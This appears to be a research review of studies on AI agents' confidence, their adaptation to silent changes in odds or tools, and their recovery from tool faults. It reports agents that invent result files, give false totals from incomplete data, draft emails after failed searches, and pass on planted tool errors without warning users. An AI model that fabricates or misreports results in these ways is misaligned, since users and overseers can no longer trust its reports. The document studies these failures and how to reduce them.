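Language-model agents can also state how likely they are to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model wrote the code, and another copy estimated the chance of success at several points:

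| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way in | Estimate three quarters in | Estimate after finishing | AUROC after finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 0.55 |

Confidence fell during the work, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would have abandoned tasks it was going to complete as readily as tasks it was going to fail. After the code was finished, confidence was high again and barely differed between successful and failed tasks.

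Asking the second copy to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates equally for good and bad code. A standard statistical correction reduced that model's ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-finding, but did not make it better at telling good code from bad. A model can therefore be nearly perfectly calibrated and still be almost unable to tell which attempts have failed.

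*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar result for long research tasks, where confidence partway through did not reliably predict failure. An agent may be confident while on the wrong track, or may recover from low confidence by changing its search. The paper recommends using the agent's final confidence to decide whether to try again. Noisy sources may make confidence even less reliable, since *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search systematically made agents overconfident.

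Even accurate confidence at each step can mislead about the whole task. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that one failed step can ruin everything that follows. If a task has ten independent steps and each has a 95% chance of success, the average confidence is 95% but the chance of completing the task is about 60%. The paper therefore compares the final outcome with a single confidence for the whole attempt, such as the last, average or lowest of the step confidences.

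Training can improve these forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model in a simulated household, rewarding it at each step for confidence close to the eventual outcome. The reward was 1 − (confidence − outcome)², with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so the model got the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

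The model mainly learned to recognise, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, although it showed early signs of this ability in a second environment. An agent can therefore start an easy task with justified confidence and keep that confidence after a tool breaks halfway through.

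## Do language-model agents notice when the odds silently change?

A language model's choices can show whether it has adapted to a change even when its stated confidence does not. In several recent tests, researchers changed the odds or which tools worked without telling the models. Many models kept choosing an option or tool well after it had stopped being the best. It is harder to tell whether they mistook the change for noise, because some of the tests contain no noise and others don't compare the models with an ideal learner.

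### A reversal task with noisy feedback

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 on a game in which they repeatedly chose between two planets and won or lost 100 coins each time. The game had three hidden states, in which the planets' chances of a win were 80% and 20%, 50% and 50%, or 20% and 80%. The prompt told the models that outcomes were partly random and that the better planet might change several times. It also listed all their earlier choices and outcomes.

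The state changed once a model had picked the target planet in at least 7 of its last 10 choices, or after 16 trials, whichever came first. The target was the better planet or, in the even state, the one that had been worse before. Under the fixed schedule, the states followed the order given above. Under the random schedule, the next state was equally likely to be either of the other two. Each model played 200 games of 250 trials under each schedule.

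| Agent | Schedule | Switches after a loss | Perseveration, in trials | Regret, in coins | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
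| People | Another task | 49.5% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

Perseveration is the number of consecutive trials after a change on which the agent kept choosing the formerly better planet. Regret is 60 coins for each choice of the worse planet, counted over at most 20 trials after a change. All three models stayed with a planet after more than 93% of wins, but they switched after a much smaller share of losses than people did.

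Wang and colleagues also fitted learning models to the choices, and the results suggested that DeepSeek and Gemini were slow to switch for different reasons. Under the fixed schedule, DeepSeek's estimated learning rate was 0.42 after wins and only 0.03 after losses, so it hardly learned from losses. Gemini's rate was about 0.25 after both, but Gemini almost always chose the planet it currently rated higher, even when the difference was small.

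### How the total can hide slow adaptation

Under the random schedule, Gemini won almost as often as people did, although it perseverated more than three times as long. One reason is that the choice of planet makes no difference in the even state. Another is that an agent that adapts quickly soon meets the 7-in-10 criterion, which changes the state again, while a slow one gets up to 16 trials in the same state. Even an agent that always knew the best planet would win only about 175 of the 250 trials.

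A random chooser would win about 125 times, because the two planets' chances of a win always add up to 100%. Gemini's 136 wins are therefore only modestly better than chance, and DeepSeek did worse than chance under both schedules. Under the fixed schedule, DeepSeek also did worse than an agent that never changed planet, which would win roughly 100 to 115 times. This suggests that DeepSeek often left a planet just before it became the better one again.

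Perseveration rose and regret fell under the random schedule. The schedules differ only in which state comes next, and this alone could produce both effects, though Wang and colleagues take them as a sign that the models commit more firmly to their choices when the environment is unpredictable. Under the fixed schedule, the better planet switches from each uneven state to the next uneven one, but under the random schedule it stays the same a quarter of the time, because the game can go from an uneven state to the even one and back.

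In those cases, staying with the old planet is correct and adds no regret, but the measure still counts it as perseveration. If regret fell to zero in a quarter of cases and stayed the same in the rest, it would fall by 25% overall. It actually fell by 21% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-5.2. If Gemini's delay after a real reversal stayed at 7.2 trials, an average perseveration count of about 18 in the cases without one would explain its whole rise in perseveration.

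DeepSeek's average perseveration, 19.6 or 27.4 trials, can exceed the 16-trial maximum length of a state because the formula keeps counting until the model first chooses the other planet, even if the state has changed again in the meantime. The figure therefore measures how long DeepSeek kept choosing the same planet, not how late it noticed a particular change.

### Do the models switch too rarely?

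Switching after every loss would be a mistake. As long as choosing one planet wins 80% of the time and choosing the other wins 20%, an agent that stays after each win and switches after each loss chooses the better planet on only 80% of trials. It wins 68% of the time, compared with 80% for an agent that stays on the better planet.

Wang and colleagues did not compare the models with an ideal observer, but a simplified version of the game shows roughly what one would do. Suppose there is no even state and the planets have a 10% chance of swapping odds on each trial. After a long run of wins, a single loss raises the probability that the odds have swapped to 37%, so the observer should stay. A second loss raises it to 72%, so it should switch. Over a whole game, this observer would switch after about 55% of its losses, or about 40% if swaps were half as frequent.

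GPT-5.2 and Gemini switched after 21% to 24% of losses, so they probably reacted too little. DeepSeek switched after only 3.5%, which is far too low. After a reversal, the wrong planet gives a loss on 80% of trials, so an agent that switched after 3.5% of losses and never after wins would take about 36 trials on average to leave it.

The human rate of 49.5% is close to the observer's, but it is a weak standard because it comes from another task. An agent that switched at random after half its losses would also score about the same, without telling chance losses from signs of change. A better test would compare how often an agent switches after losses the observer would ignore with how often it switches after losses that should make it switch.

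One possible cause of perseveration is that models copy what is already in their prompt. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which language-model agents favoured the action they had taken most often and the one that had looked best so far. In the planet game, such a habit would get stronger the longer a model stayed with one planet, because that planet would take up more of the list of past choices.

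Training on human choices does not necessarily help a model adapt when the odds change. Centaur is a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, including reversal tasks. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that when Centaur chose for itself in a game with one reversal, its shift away from the old option was weak and highly variable. In some of the 32 runs, it did not adapt at all.

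Other results show that language models can switch quickly. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), some models, like some people, adapted to a new context after a single error and responded correctly to items they had not yet seen in that context. But the researchers sorted sessions by whether the next response after the error was above chance, so the fast recovery in the "inference" group doesn't show how often models adapt this quickly.

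### When the working tools silently change

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested agents in a setting closer to ordinary work. Each agent handled up to 90 requests in one session, and each request was to find a meeting time and draft an email. The agent had three groups of search tools, A, B and C, which did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at any time, and the others returned only a failure message.

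Group A worked for the first 15 requests, and group B for the next 25. Ye then split each session into three versions. A started working again in one, C worked for the first time in another, and B kept working in the third, the control. After 25 more requests, the control ended, and Ye again split each of the other two into three versions, for another 25 requests. Ye ran the whole set 16 times with each of four models.

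The main measure, *set-shifting accuracy*, starts with the share of search calls that go to the working group in each period after a change. It then multiplies the shares together. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group in each of two periods scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if it completes every task. Ye therefore also recorded task completion, which required at least one call to the working group and all the necessary supporting tools. These are the results after the first split:

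| Model | Accuracy, B keeps working | Accuracy, back to A | Accuracy, on to C | Tasks completed, B keeps working | Tasks completed, on to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 94% | 66% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 80% | 39% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 98% | 87% |

The control shows that a low accuracy score is not enough to diagnose perseveration. GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 when nothing changed and 0.27 when the working group went back to A. Its score was low because it habitually called several groups, which Ye calls the *retention* profile. This uses extra calls, but the agent usually still reaches a working tool. DeepSeek's score halved when the working group changed. It showed the *concentration* profile, in which an agent commits to one group and often leaves out the working one after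 a change.

Not every failure after a change was perseveration either. By the end of the period when B worked, DeepSeek had settled on B in 12 of 16 runs, sending it at least 80% of its calls. In those runs, when DeepSeek left C out after C took over, it almost always went back to B. MiMo had settled on B in only 2 of 16 runs, so it mostly failed to learn which group worked in the first place.

Clearer error messages did not improve accuracy in a small follow-up. When failed tools returned a message that they were temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5's accuracy on one sequence of changes went from 0.06 to 0.05, and DeepSeek's went from 0.36 to 0.34.

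One of DeepSeek's runs suggests that an agent may notice a tool's failure but have less reason to replace the tool if it can produce a plausible result without it. The agent used group A from the start and kept using it after both changes. When two searches failed, it noted "All failed", took some times from a supporting time-zone tool and drafted the email anyway. The user had asked for a morning meeting and the time-zone tool had returned only afternoon times, but nothing forced the agent to look further.

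### Would "switch after a failure" work with noisy tools?

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded, switch to another group as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups within a request. GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. The weaker models barely improved. MiMo went from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini from 0.25 to 0.32.

GPT-5.5's sixfold rise in accuracy overstates its improvement, because most of the rise came from dropping unnecessary calls. The accuracy measure penalises calls to several groups, which the instruction told the agent not to make. The instruction also fixed a real problem. When C was the working group, GPT-5.5 left it out of 18% of requests without the instruction and none with it. DeepSeek gained more in reliability, since its rate of leaving out C fell from 36% to zero.

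The test also contains no noise. In Ye's code, a search tool always succeeds if its group is the one currently working and always fails otherwise. A single failure therefore proves that the agent is using the wrong group, and the ideal response is to switch at once. This means the test measures whether agents act on clear evidence of a change, but not whether they can tell a change from a chance failure. Ye suggests random tool failures as a topic for future work.

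If working tools sometimes failed by chance, the same instruction would cause needless switching. Suppose that one of three groups works, apart from chance failures, while the other two always fail, and that the working group changes every 25 calls. After each failure, the agent tries the other groups in turn. The table shows roughly how many of the 25 calls would go to groups that don't work:

| Chance failures of the working group | Switch after one failure | Switch after two failures in a row |
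|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| 30% | 10.9 | 8.4 |

Switching at once is better with very reliable tools, but at a 10% failure rate it wastes about 50% more calls than retrying once. The rule also works badly when the alternative only partly works. If one search service fails on 10% of calls and its backup fails on 40%, an agent following the rule would make a fifth of its calls to the backup. Its overall failure rate would be 16%, compared with 10% if it stayed with the better service.

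The experiment gives no evidence that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek would ignore the instruction when it stopped making sense. Following the instruction well raised the score, so the models that benefited most could also be the ones it would mislead most in a noisy setting.

### Small models and a drifting task

Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, tested small models that return a choice directly, without reasoning in text first. In one task, the better of two options reversed several times during each of ten runs. Three models adapted well:

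| Model | Best option, whole task | First five trials after a reversal | Trials 15 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nox | 69% | 55% | 83% |
| Intern-Decision | 66% | 42% | 91% |
| Jev | 64% | 37% | 85% |

Intern-Decision was the most accurate of the three once it had adapted, but Nox did better overall because it lost less just after reversals. Four other models still chose the best option 43% to 55% of the time in trials 15 to 19, which is close to chance.

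Minitaur, a model trained on human choices, picked the same option on all 800 trials. The probability it assigned to that option varied from 56% to 93%, but the model always took the option with the higher probability. An agent's internal estimate can therefore move in response to outcomes without changing what the agent does.

Hou also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person or model has to discover a sorting rule that later changes without warning. Laya, the smallest model, sorted 25% of cards correctly, the same as guessing, while Llama managed 31% and people 50%. Laya repeated the previous rule on 15% of trials and Llama on 29%, but Laya's lower rate doesn't show that it was more flexible because, like MiMo with its tools, it had little to unlearn. On a small subset of the decisions, Claude models that reasoned before answering got 64% to 66% right, so reading the task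 as text does not prevent a model from learning the rule.

Reasoning also helped in an experiment with gradual drift. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared language models with 31 people who had played the same game over 300 rounds. The average rewards of the game's four options drifted, and each reward also contained noise. Models that answered directly fell behind people much faster than models that reasoned first, which came close to human performance in some versions of the game. Overall, people still outperformed both the models and standard bandit algorithms.

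In that game, deciding when to recheck an option was harder than separating noise from drift. If the agent observed an option every round, a Kalman filter with the game's settings would use a learning rate of about a half, so one or two outcomes would give a good estimate. But if the agent didn't visit an option for 50 rounds, the option's average would typically move by about four times the standard deviation of the noise. Zhang and colleagues found that the models were worse than people at choosing uncertain options to learn about them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

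### Networks that learn how fast to learn

The language models in these tests had general training, and their developers did not train them specifically to track changing odds. Other researchers have trained networks for this purpose, using *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which slow learning across many tasks produces a network that learns quickly within each new one. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes the procedure for a network that carries an internal memory from one step to the next:

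1. The researchers draw a new task at random, such as two options whose chances of reward change slowly or quickly.
2. At each step, the network receives its last action and reward, updates its memory and chooses again.
3. A training algorithm makes small adjustments to the network's connections so that it earns more reward over the task.
4. After thousands of tasks, the researchers freeze the connections and test the network on new tasks.

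From then on, the network can adapt only through its memory. During training, it earns more if it relies on recent outcomes when the odds change quickly and on a longer history when they change slowly. In the 2016 experiment, the network received no signal of which kind of task it was in except its own rewards. Its choices still fitted a higher learning rate in the faster-changing tasks, and it earned more than a learner with the best fixed rate, 0.5.

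Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, gave such a network the stable and volatile blocks that Behrens and colleagues had used with people. Like people, the network learned faster in the volatile blocks. About 37% of its internal units tracked the volatility. Its learning rates within a block were thousands of times larger than the 0.00005 that the training algorithm had used to adjust its connections, so the fast learning was a skill the network had acquired.

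The result does not show that the network could separate change from noise. In training, the better option produced a reward 75% of the time in stable periods and 100% of the time in volatile ones. Volatile periods contained no noise, so the network could have learned to react strongly whenever outcomes were very consistent. This explanation is less likely because the better option's chance of reward was similar in both kinds of test block (75% and 80%), and the researchers report similar results after training without the link between volatility and noise. But they did not vary noise on its own, so it is unknown whether the network would learn more slowly when noise increased.

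Animals may learn to learn in a similar way. Researchers trained mice on a reversal task with random rewards, and over many sessions the mice became better at adjusting from trial to trial. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* reports that this improvement required changes in the connections between cells in the orbitofrontal cortex. Expert mice did not need these changes to keep learning within a session. This fits the idea that a slow learning process builds a fast one.

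### Does the skill transfer to new environments?

A network trained this way learns assumptions from its training tasks, including how often change happens. If all its training tasks changed every few dozen steps, it has in effect learned a high hazard rate, and it may treat ordinary noise as a change when it uses a tool that breaks only once in 1,000 calls.

The 2016 experiments directly tested transfer, but only on tasks whose odds stayed fixed. The researchers trained networks on pairs of options whose chances of reward were linked, always adding up to 100%. Networks trained on easy pairs (10% and 90%) or medium ones (25% and 75%) did as well on hard pairs (40% and 60%) as networks trained on the hard pairs, or slightly better. Networks trained on hard pairs did relatively poorly on easier ones. All the networks trained on linked pairs did worse than networks trained on independent options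 when the two chances were no longer linked. They had learned to treat a failure of one option as evidence in favor of the other, which it no longer was.

*One for All* (2026), a newer theoretical paper, deals with much larger differences between tasks. It describes how a transformer, the type of network behind language models, could use the examples in its input to evaluate actions in different kinds of robot task. The researchers built the layers to carry out a particular calculation instead of training a whole transformer and testing what it learned. Their experiments therefore show that a transformer can represent such a method, but not that ordinary training will produce one.

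*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt only through their *context*, the record of actions, outcomes and other information in their input. After a change, part of the record is out of date, and the agent has to work out which part. Old records can become useful again if earlier conditions return, as when group A started working again in Ye's test.

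A model may adapt slowly because its training included no tasks in which old evidence stopped being valid, or because the software around it keeps supplying outdated records. Run and Ding argue that good average reward and success on new tasks are not enough to show that an agent can adapt to change. They recommend measuring how quickly it recovers after a change and how much outdated information harms its performance.

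They propose judging a piece of context by how much removing it improves or worsens the agent's decisions. In the planet game, a researcher could show a model only the outcomes since the last reversal and compare its choices with those it makes from the full history. If it switched sooner with the shorter record, the old outcomes were delaying the switch. If it still switched late, the problem would be how it responds to new losses, which a better memory system would not fix.

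## Can agents tell a passing fault from a lasting one?

An agent trying to tell noise from change is often deciding how to respond to a tool that has just failed. It should retry if the fault is passing, and otherwise try another route or stop in an orderly way.

A retry also provides evidence about whether a fault will last. Suppose half of all faults last, and the others each have a 50% chance of clearing before each retry. The probability that the fault is lasting is 50% after the first failure, 67% after one failed retry and 80% after two. The chance that the next retry works falls from 25% to 17% and then 10%. But an agent can reason this way only if it has noticed the fault, and in several tests from 2026 agents often didn't.

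### Four kinds of fault

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, presented ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without faults and once with each of four kinds of fault. A fault can be visible ("explicit") or hidden ("implicit"), and passing ("transient") or lasting ("permanent"):

| | Passing: affects only the first call | Lasting: affects every call |
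|---|---|---|
| **Visible: an error message** | "Service Temporarily Unavailable" (code 503); the agent should retry | "Tool Permanently Removed" (code 410); the agent should switch or stop |
| **Hidden: wrong data in the right format** | A negative price; the agent should notice and retry | A negative price every time; the agent should notice, then switch or stop |

Each task is a graph of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. The tasks have four levels of complexity. At the first, the calls form a single chain with no alternatives, so a lasting fault makes the task impossible and the agent should stop. At the second, another tool or a short series of tools can replace a failed one. At the third, the agent may have to replace a whole series with another, and tasks at the fourth contain several such choices. The fault affects whichever alternative the agent tries first and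 leaves the others working, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

Besides overall success, Zhu and colleagues measured the *recovery rate*, which is how often the agent retried, switched or stopped as it should in runs with a fault. They also measured the *recovery cost*, which is one minus the ratio of the fewest calls needed to the calls the agent used. An agent that used eight calls when four were enough has a recovery cost of 0.5. Because a failed run counts as 1, a high average recovery cost may reflect failures more than wasted calls.

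Five of the nine models tested by June 2026 appear below. Each pair of numbers gives the success rate with an ordinary prompt, then the rate with a warning that tools may fail.

| Model | No fault | Visible, passing | Visible, lasting | Hidden, passing | Hidden, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49 → 76% | 27 → 40% | 6 → 28% | 6 → 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71% | 60 → 65% | 30 → 43% | 7 → 43% | 9 → 34% |
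| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 68 → 71% | 35 → 47% | 12 → 26% | 10 → 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 60 → 66% | 33 → 37% | 8 → 15% | 9 → 17% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57% | 37 → 44% | 23 → 25% | 10 → 9% | 7 → 9% |

With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost as well under visible passing faults as without any fault. Hidden faults remained a serious problem for every model. GPT-5.5's average success across the four kinds rose from 31% to 44%.

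Larger models were not much better at recovering from faults. Among the six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point rise in success when there were no faults, but only a 5-point rise in recovery. These models come from several developers, so size is not the only difference between them.

### Noticing a fault and judging how long it will last

The recovery rates show that detecting bad output is a separate obstacle from judging whether it will last. With the warning, agents recovered from 81% of passing faults when the faults were visible but only about 28% when they were hidden. Calling again is the right response in both cases, since the next call returns good data, but the agent has to notice a hidden fault for itself. Zhu and colleagues designed the wrong data to be obvious to a careful reader, such as Tokyo's weather in answer to a question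 about Beijing.

Agents recovered from 81% of passing visible faults but 38% of lasting ones. The error codes already indicated whether a fault would last, so this gap doesn't show that agents misjudged persistence. Lasting faults are also harder to handle, because the agent must find another route or stop instead of repeating the call. Agents had to infer persistence from repeated results only when faults were hidden, and they recovered from about 18% of lasting hidden faults.

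The warning alerted agents to faults, but it also instructed them to check whether data made sense and to stop and report if no tool could complete a step. The ordinary prompt instructed them to complete every part of the task and didn't mention stopping. On single-chain tasks with a visible lasting fault, where stopping was the only correct response, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rose from 9% to 60% with the warning. Some of this gain may come from permission to stop.

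Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with faults, so their results don't show whether it also makes agents halt needlessly when the tools work.

### Telling the agent what kind of fault it is

Smaller models often fail to retry even after a clear temporary error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found that five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of such cases. The researchers then had the software that runs the model follow the error with a short new message stating whether the agent should retry, correct the call or give up.

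On ToolMaze's visible faults, the note raised success by 14 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The software inferred the kind of fault from the error text, and its advice was correct for only 30% of the errors. A version given the exact kind of fault raised success by another 17 to 18.5 points. Correctly identifying the fault therefore seems to help these models a lot, although that version also delivered its advice differently.

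Woo and colleagues also gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service. When the service refused access, the agent without the note invented a result file in 33% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. With the note, it reported the problem after a single request in all 12 runs. When the service was only temporarily unavailable, Qwen3-32B succeeded in every run with the note and in half the runs without it, but Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with the note. Each of these percentages comes from only six runs.

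### Agents that accept bad data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on real files and databases. In one case, because of a fault, the agent received only half the rows of a sales table. It added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

Across 2,100 runs with Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, agents gave a false answer 38% of the time when data was incomplete. When the system denied permission, they gave a false answer in 15% of runs and admitted failure in 78%. After faults that returned incomplete or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. They usually didn't consider whether the fault would pass.

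Kaynar and colleagues found that instructing an agent not to invent data reduced false answers after visible errors but not after incomplete data. They also added a second model and automatic checks to monitor the agent, which cut the rate of false answers from 17% to 11% overall, but the rate for incomplete data was still 32%, down from 38%. A total based on half the rows is consistent with everything the tool returned, so checking it against the tool's output can't reveal the error.

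Other agents notice the problem but use the bad data anyway. Yang, Song and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026). They planted wrong answers in web search results, false claims in summaries by another language model, and wrong numbers in the output of a program that ran code. They measured how often the agent used the planted content in its final answer. The last column covers only items the model had answered correctly at least two times out of three without the tool.

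| Tool | Adopted a plausible error | Adopted it despite knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents adopted the planted search answer about 13% of the time even when it had nothing to do with the question, such as "11" for the German chancellor. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted plausible errors about half the time.

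Preferring a search result to memory is often reasonable, because the fact may have changed since the model's training. That reason doesn't apply to arithmetic. When the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B adopted a wrong result from the code tool, its reasoning included mention of a conflict in 96% of cases and the correct value in 64%. Across search and code execution, only 4% of the answers that adopted planted content included a warning to the user.

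An agent can therefore detect an error and still fail to act on it. Yang and colleagues found further evidence inside three open models. Using the models' internal activity, a simple classifier could tell correct code results from corrupted ones almost perfectly.

Telling agents to compare search results with their prior knowledge lowered the adoption of planted errors from 75% to 68% across six models, but it also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94% to 91%. Telling them to verify conflicting results with more tool calls lowered adoption only to 70% but left accuracy unchanged. More searches were of limited use because each question had one fixed wrong answer. If a fault is lasting and hidden, repeating the call can make the error look confirmed.

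### Performance under noise, and training for it

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, added disturbances to existing agent benchmarks while keeping the tasks solvable. Their "noise" is broader than known noise, since it includes contradictory requests from users and misleading results from tools as well as failed calls. Across 24 models, it lowered scores by 20.8% on average. These are some of the success rates on customer-service tasks, with the models' reasoning switched on:

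| Model | No noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 87% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 65% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 55% | 37% |

Tool noise did more damage than user noise, perhaps because an agent can often guess what a confused user means but can't guess what a failed tool would have returned. Disturbances in the middle of a task generally did more damage than early or late ones.

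The paper reports that models with reasoning on were usually less robust and often built elaborate explanations around the noise. But in its own results on the customer-service tasks, six of the eight models tested both ways lost a smaller share of their score to tool noise with reasoning on. Kaynar and colleagues also found that reasoning helped, with false answers rising from 17% to 26% when they removed it.

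Agents can learn to handle such conditions better. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a mixture of clean and noisy attempts at the same tasks. They increased the noise only when the model's success rate under the current noise was within five points of its clean rate, and at most half of the attempts were noisy. For Qwen3-8B on food-delivery tasks, the average success rates were:

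| Training | Tested with noise | Tested without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 13.8% |
| Clean attempts only | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| Clean and noisy attempts | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| Noisy attempts only | 13.3% | 14.8% |

Mixed training helped in both noisy and clean conditions, while training on noise alone removed most of the benefit. An agent that never sees a tool working normally may struggle to learn what normal looks like. On retail tasks, mixed training also reduced tool calls under noise from 13.9 to 11.4, with little change in clean conditions.

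Training and testing used almost the same categories of noise, so the gains may be smaller for unfamiliar faults. Neither paper reports separate results for passing and lasting faults, so the trained model may have become better at coping with bad outcomes without becoming better at judging whether they will last.

### Checking the actual state before a retry

A retry can do harm if the action has already worked. When a request to send an email times out, the email may already have gone out, and a retry would then send a second copy. The agent therefore needs to know what its first call did as well as whether the fault will pass.

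*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) presents software that checks the state after a failure whose outcome is unclear. For an invoice, it looks for a row with the right number and amount, and reports success if it finds one. It retries only if the check shows that the action didn't happen, and it attaches an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the receiving system ignore a repeated request.

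A test in August 2026 compared Gemini Flash-Lite agents with and without the checks, in a simulator with two tasks and 25 runs per condition. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer account and send one welcome message. At the highest level of faults, an agent that retried without checking completed this task in 64% of runs, while an agent with the checks completed it in all of them. The share of runs with repeated actions fell from 72% to 20% on this task, and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task.

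Checking seems to matter more than retrying. In a separate comparison, the agent succeeded in about 58% of runs when it retried without checking, 80% when it checked but never retried, and 72% when it did both. The method needs a hand-written check for each kind of action, and the check can fail if the system is slow to display an update.

Some models can also choose a safe retry, but the choice may depend on irrelevant wording. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 models a valid idempotency key and an extra key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

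### Flaky tests: when the noise rate is known

Programmers face the same question when a software test fails. A *flaky test* can pass or fail on the same code, so a failure may be due to chance or may mean that the latest edit broke something. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research estimating that 2 to 16% of test failures in large projects are flaky.

Unlike most tool failures, chance test failures are easy to measure beforehand. *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (2024) describes how engineers at the software company SAP divide a test's flaky runs by all its runs over a period. Suppose 10% of edits break a certain test, and a broken test always fails. If the test also fails by chance 2% of the time, one failure after an edit means an 85% probability that the edit broke it. If it fails by chance 30% of the time, the probability is only 27%, and two more failures in a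 row raise it to 80%.

The order of past results also helps, as it does with response times. Of two tests that each failed half the time, one that passed 50 times and then failed 50 times has probably broken, while one that kept alternating is probably flaky. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023) describes a method that uses the *flip rate*, which is how often a test's result changes from one run to the next, together with the entropy of past results.

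If a test has no history, engineers can rerun it. If it fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) calculates that 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of exposing a test that fails once in 1,000 runs, but less than a 10% chance if it fails once in 10,000. The paper therefore recommends a few reruns for each code change and many more before a release. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) uses the same formula to calculate how many times to rerun a test that has just failed for a 95% chance of at least one pass. It takes five reruns if the test passes half the time and 29 if it passes 10% of the time.

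The formula assumes that runs are independent, which is often untrue. Some tests fail only after certain other tests have run, so repeating them in the same order produces the same failure. According to *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024), one study found that the automatic reruns in Maven, a common programming tool, could confirm only 23% of flaky failures. The paper also describes how crash reports from users rose sharply when Firefox developers dismissed failures of flaky tests as noise.

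Coding agents can add to the problem by writing flaky tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that an automatic check flagged 43.5% of agents' tests as possibly flaky, compared with 30.1% of people's tests. The agents' tests more often relied on random values or files on disk. The check looks only for warning signs, so the flagged tests are not confirmed to be flaky.

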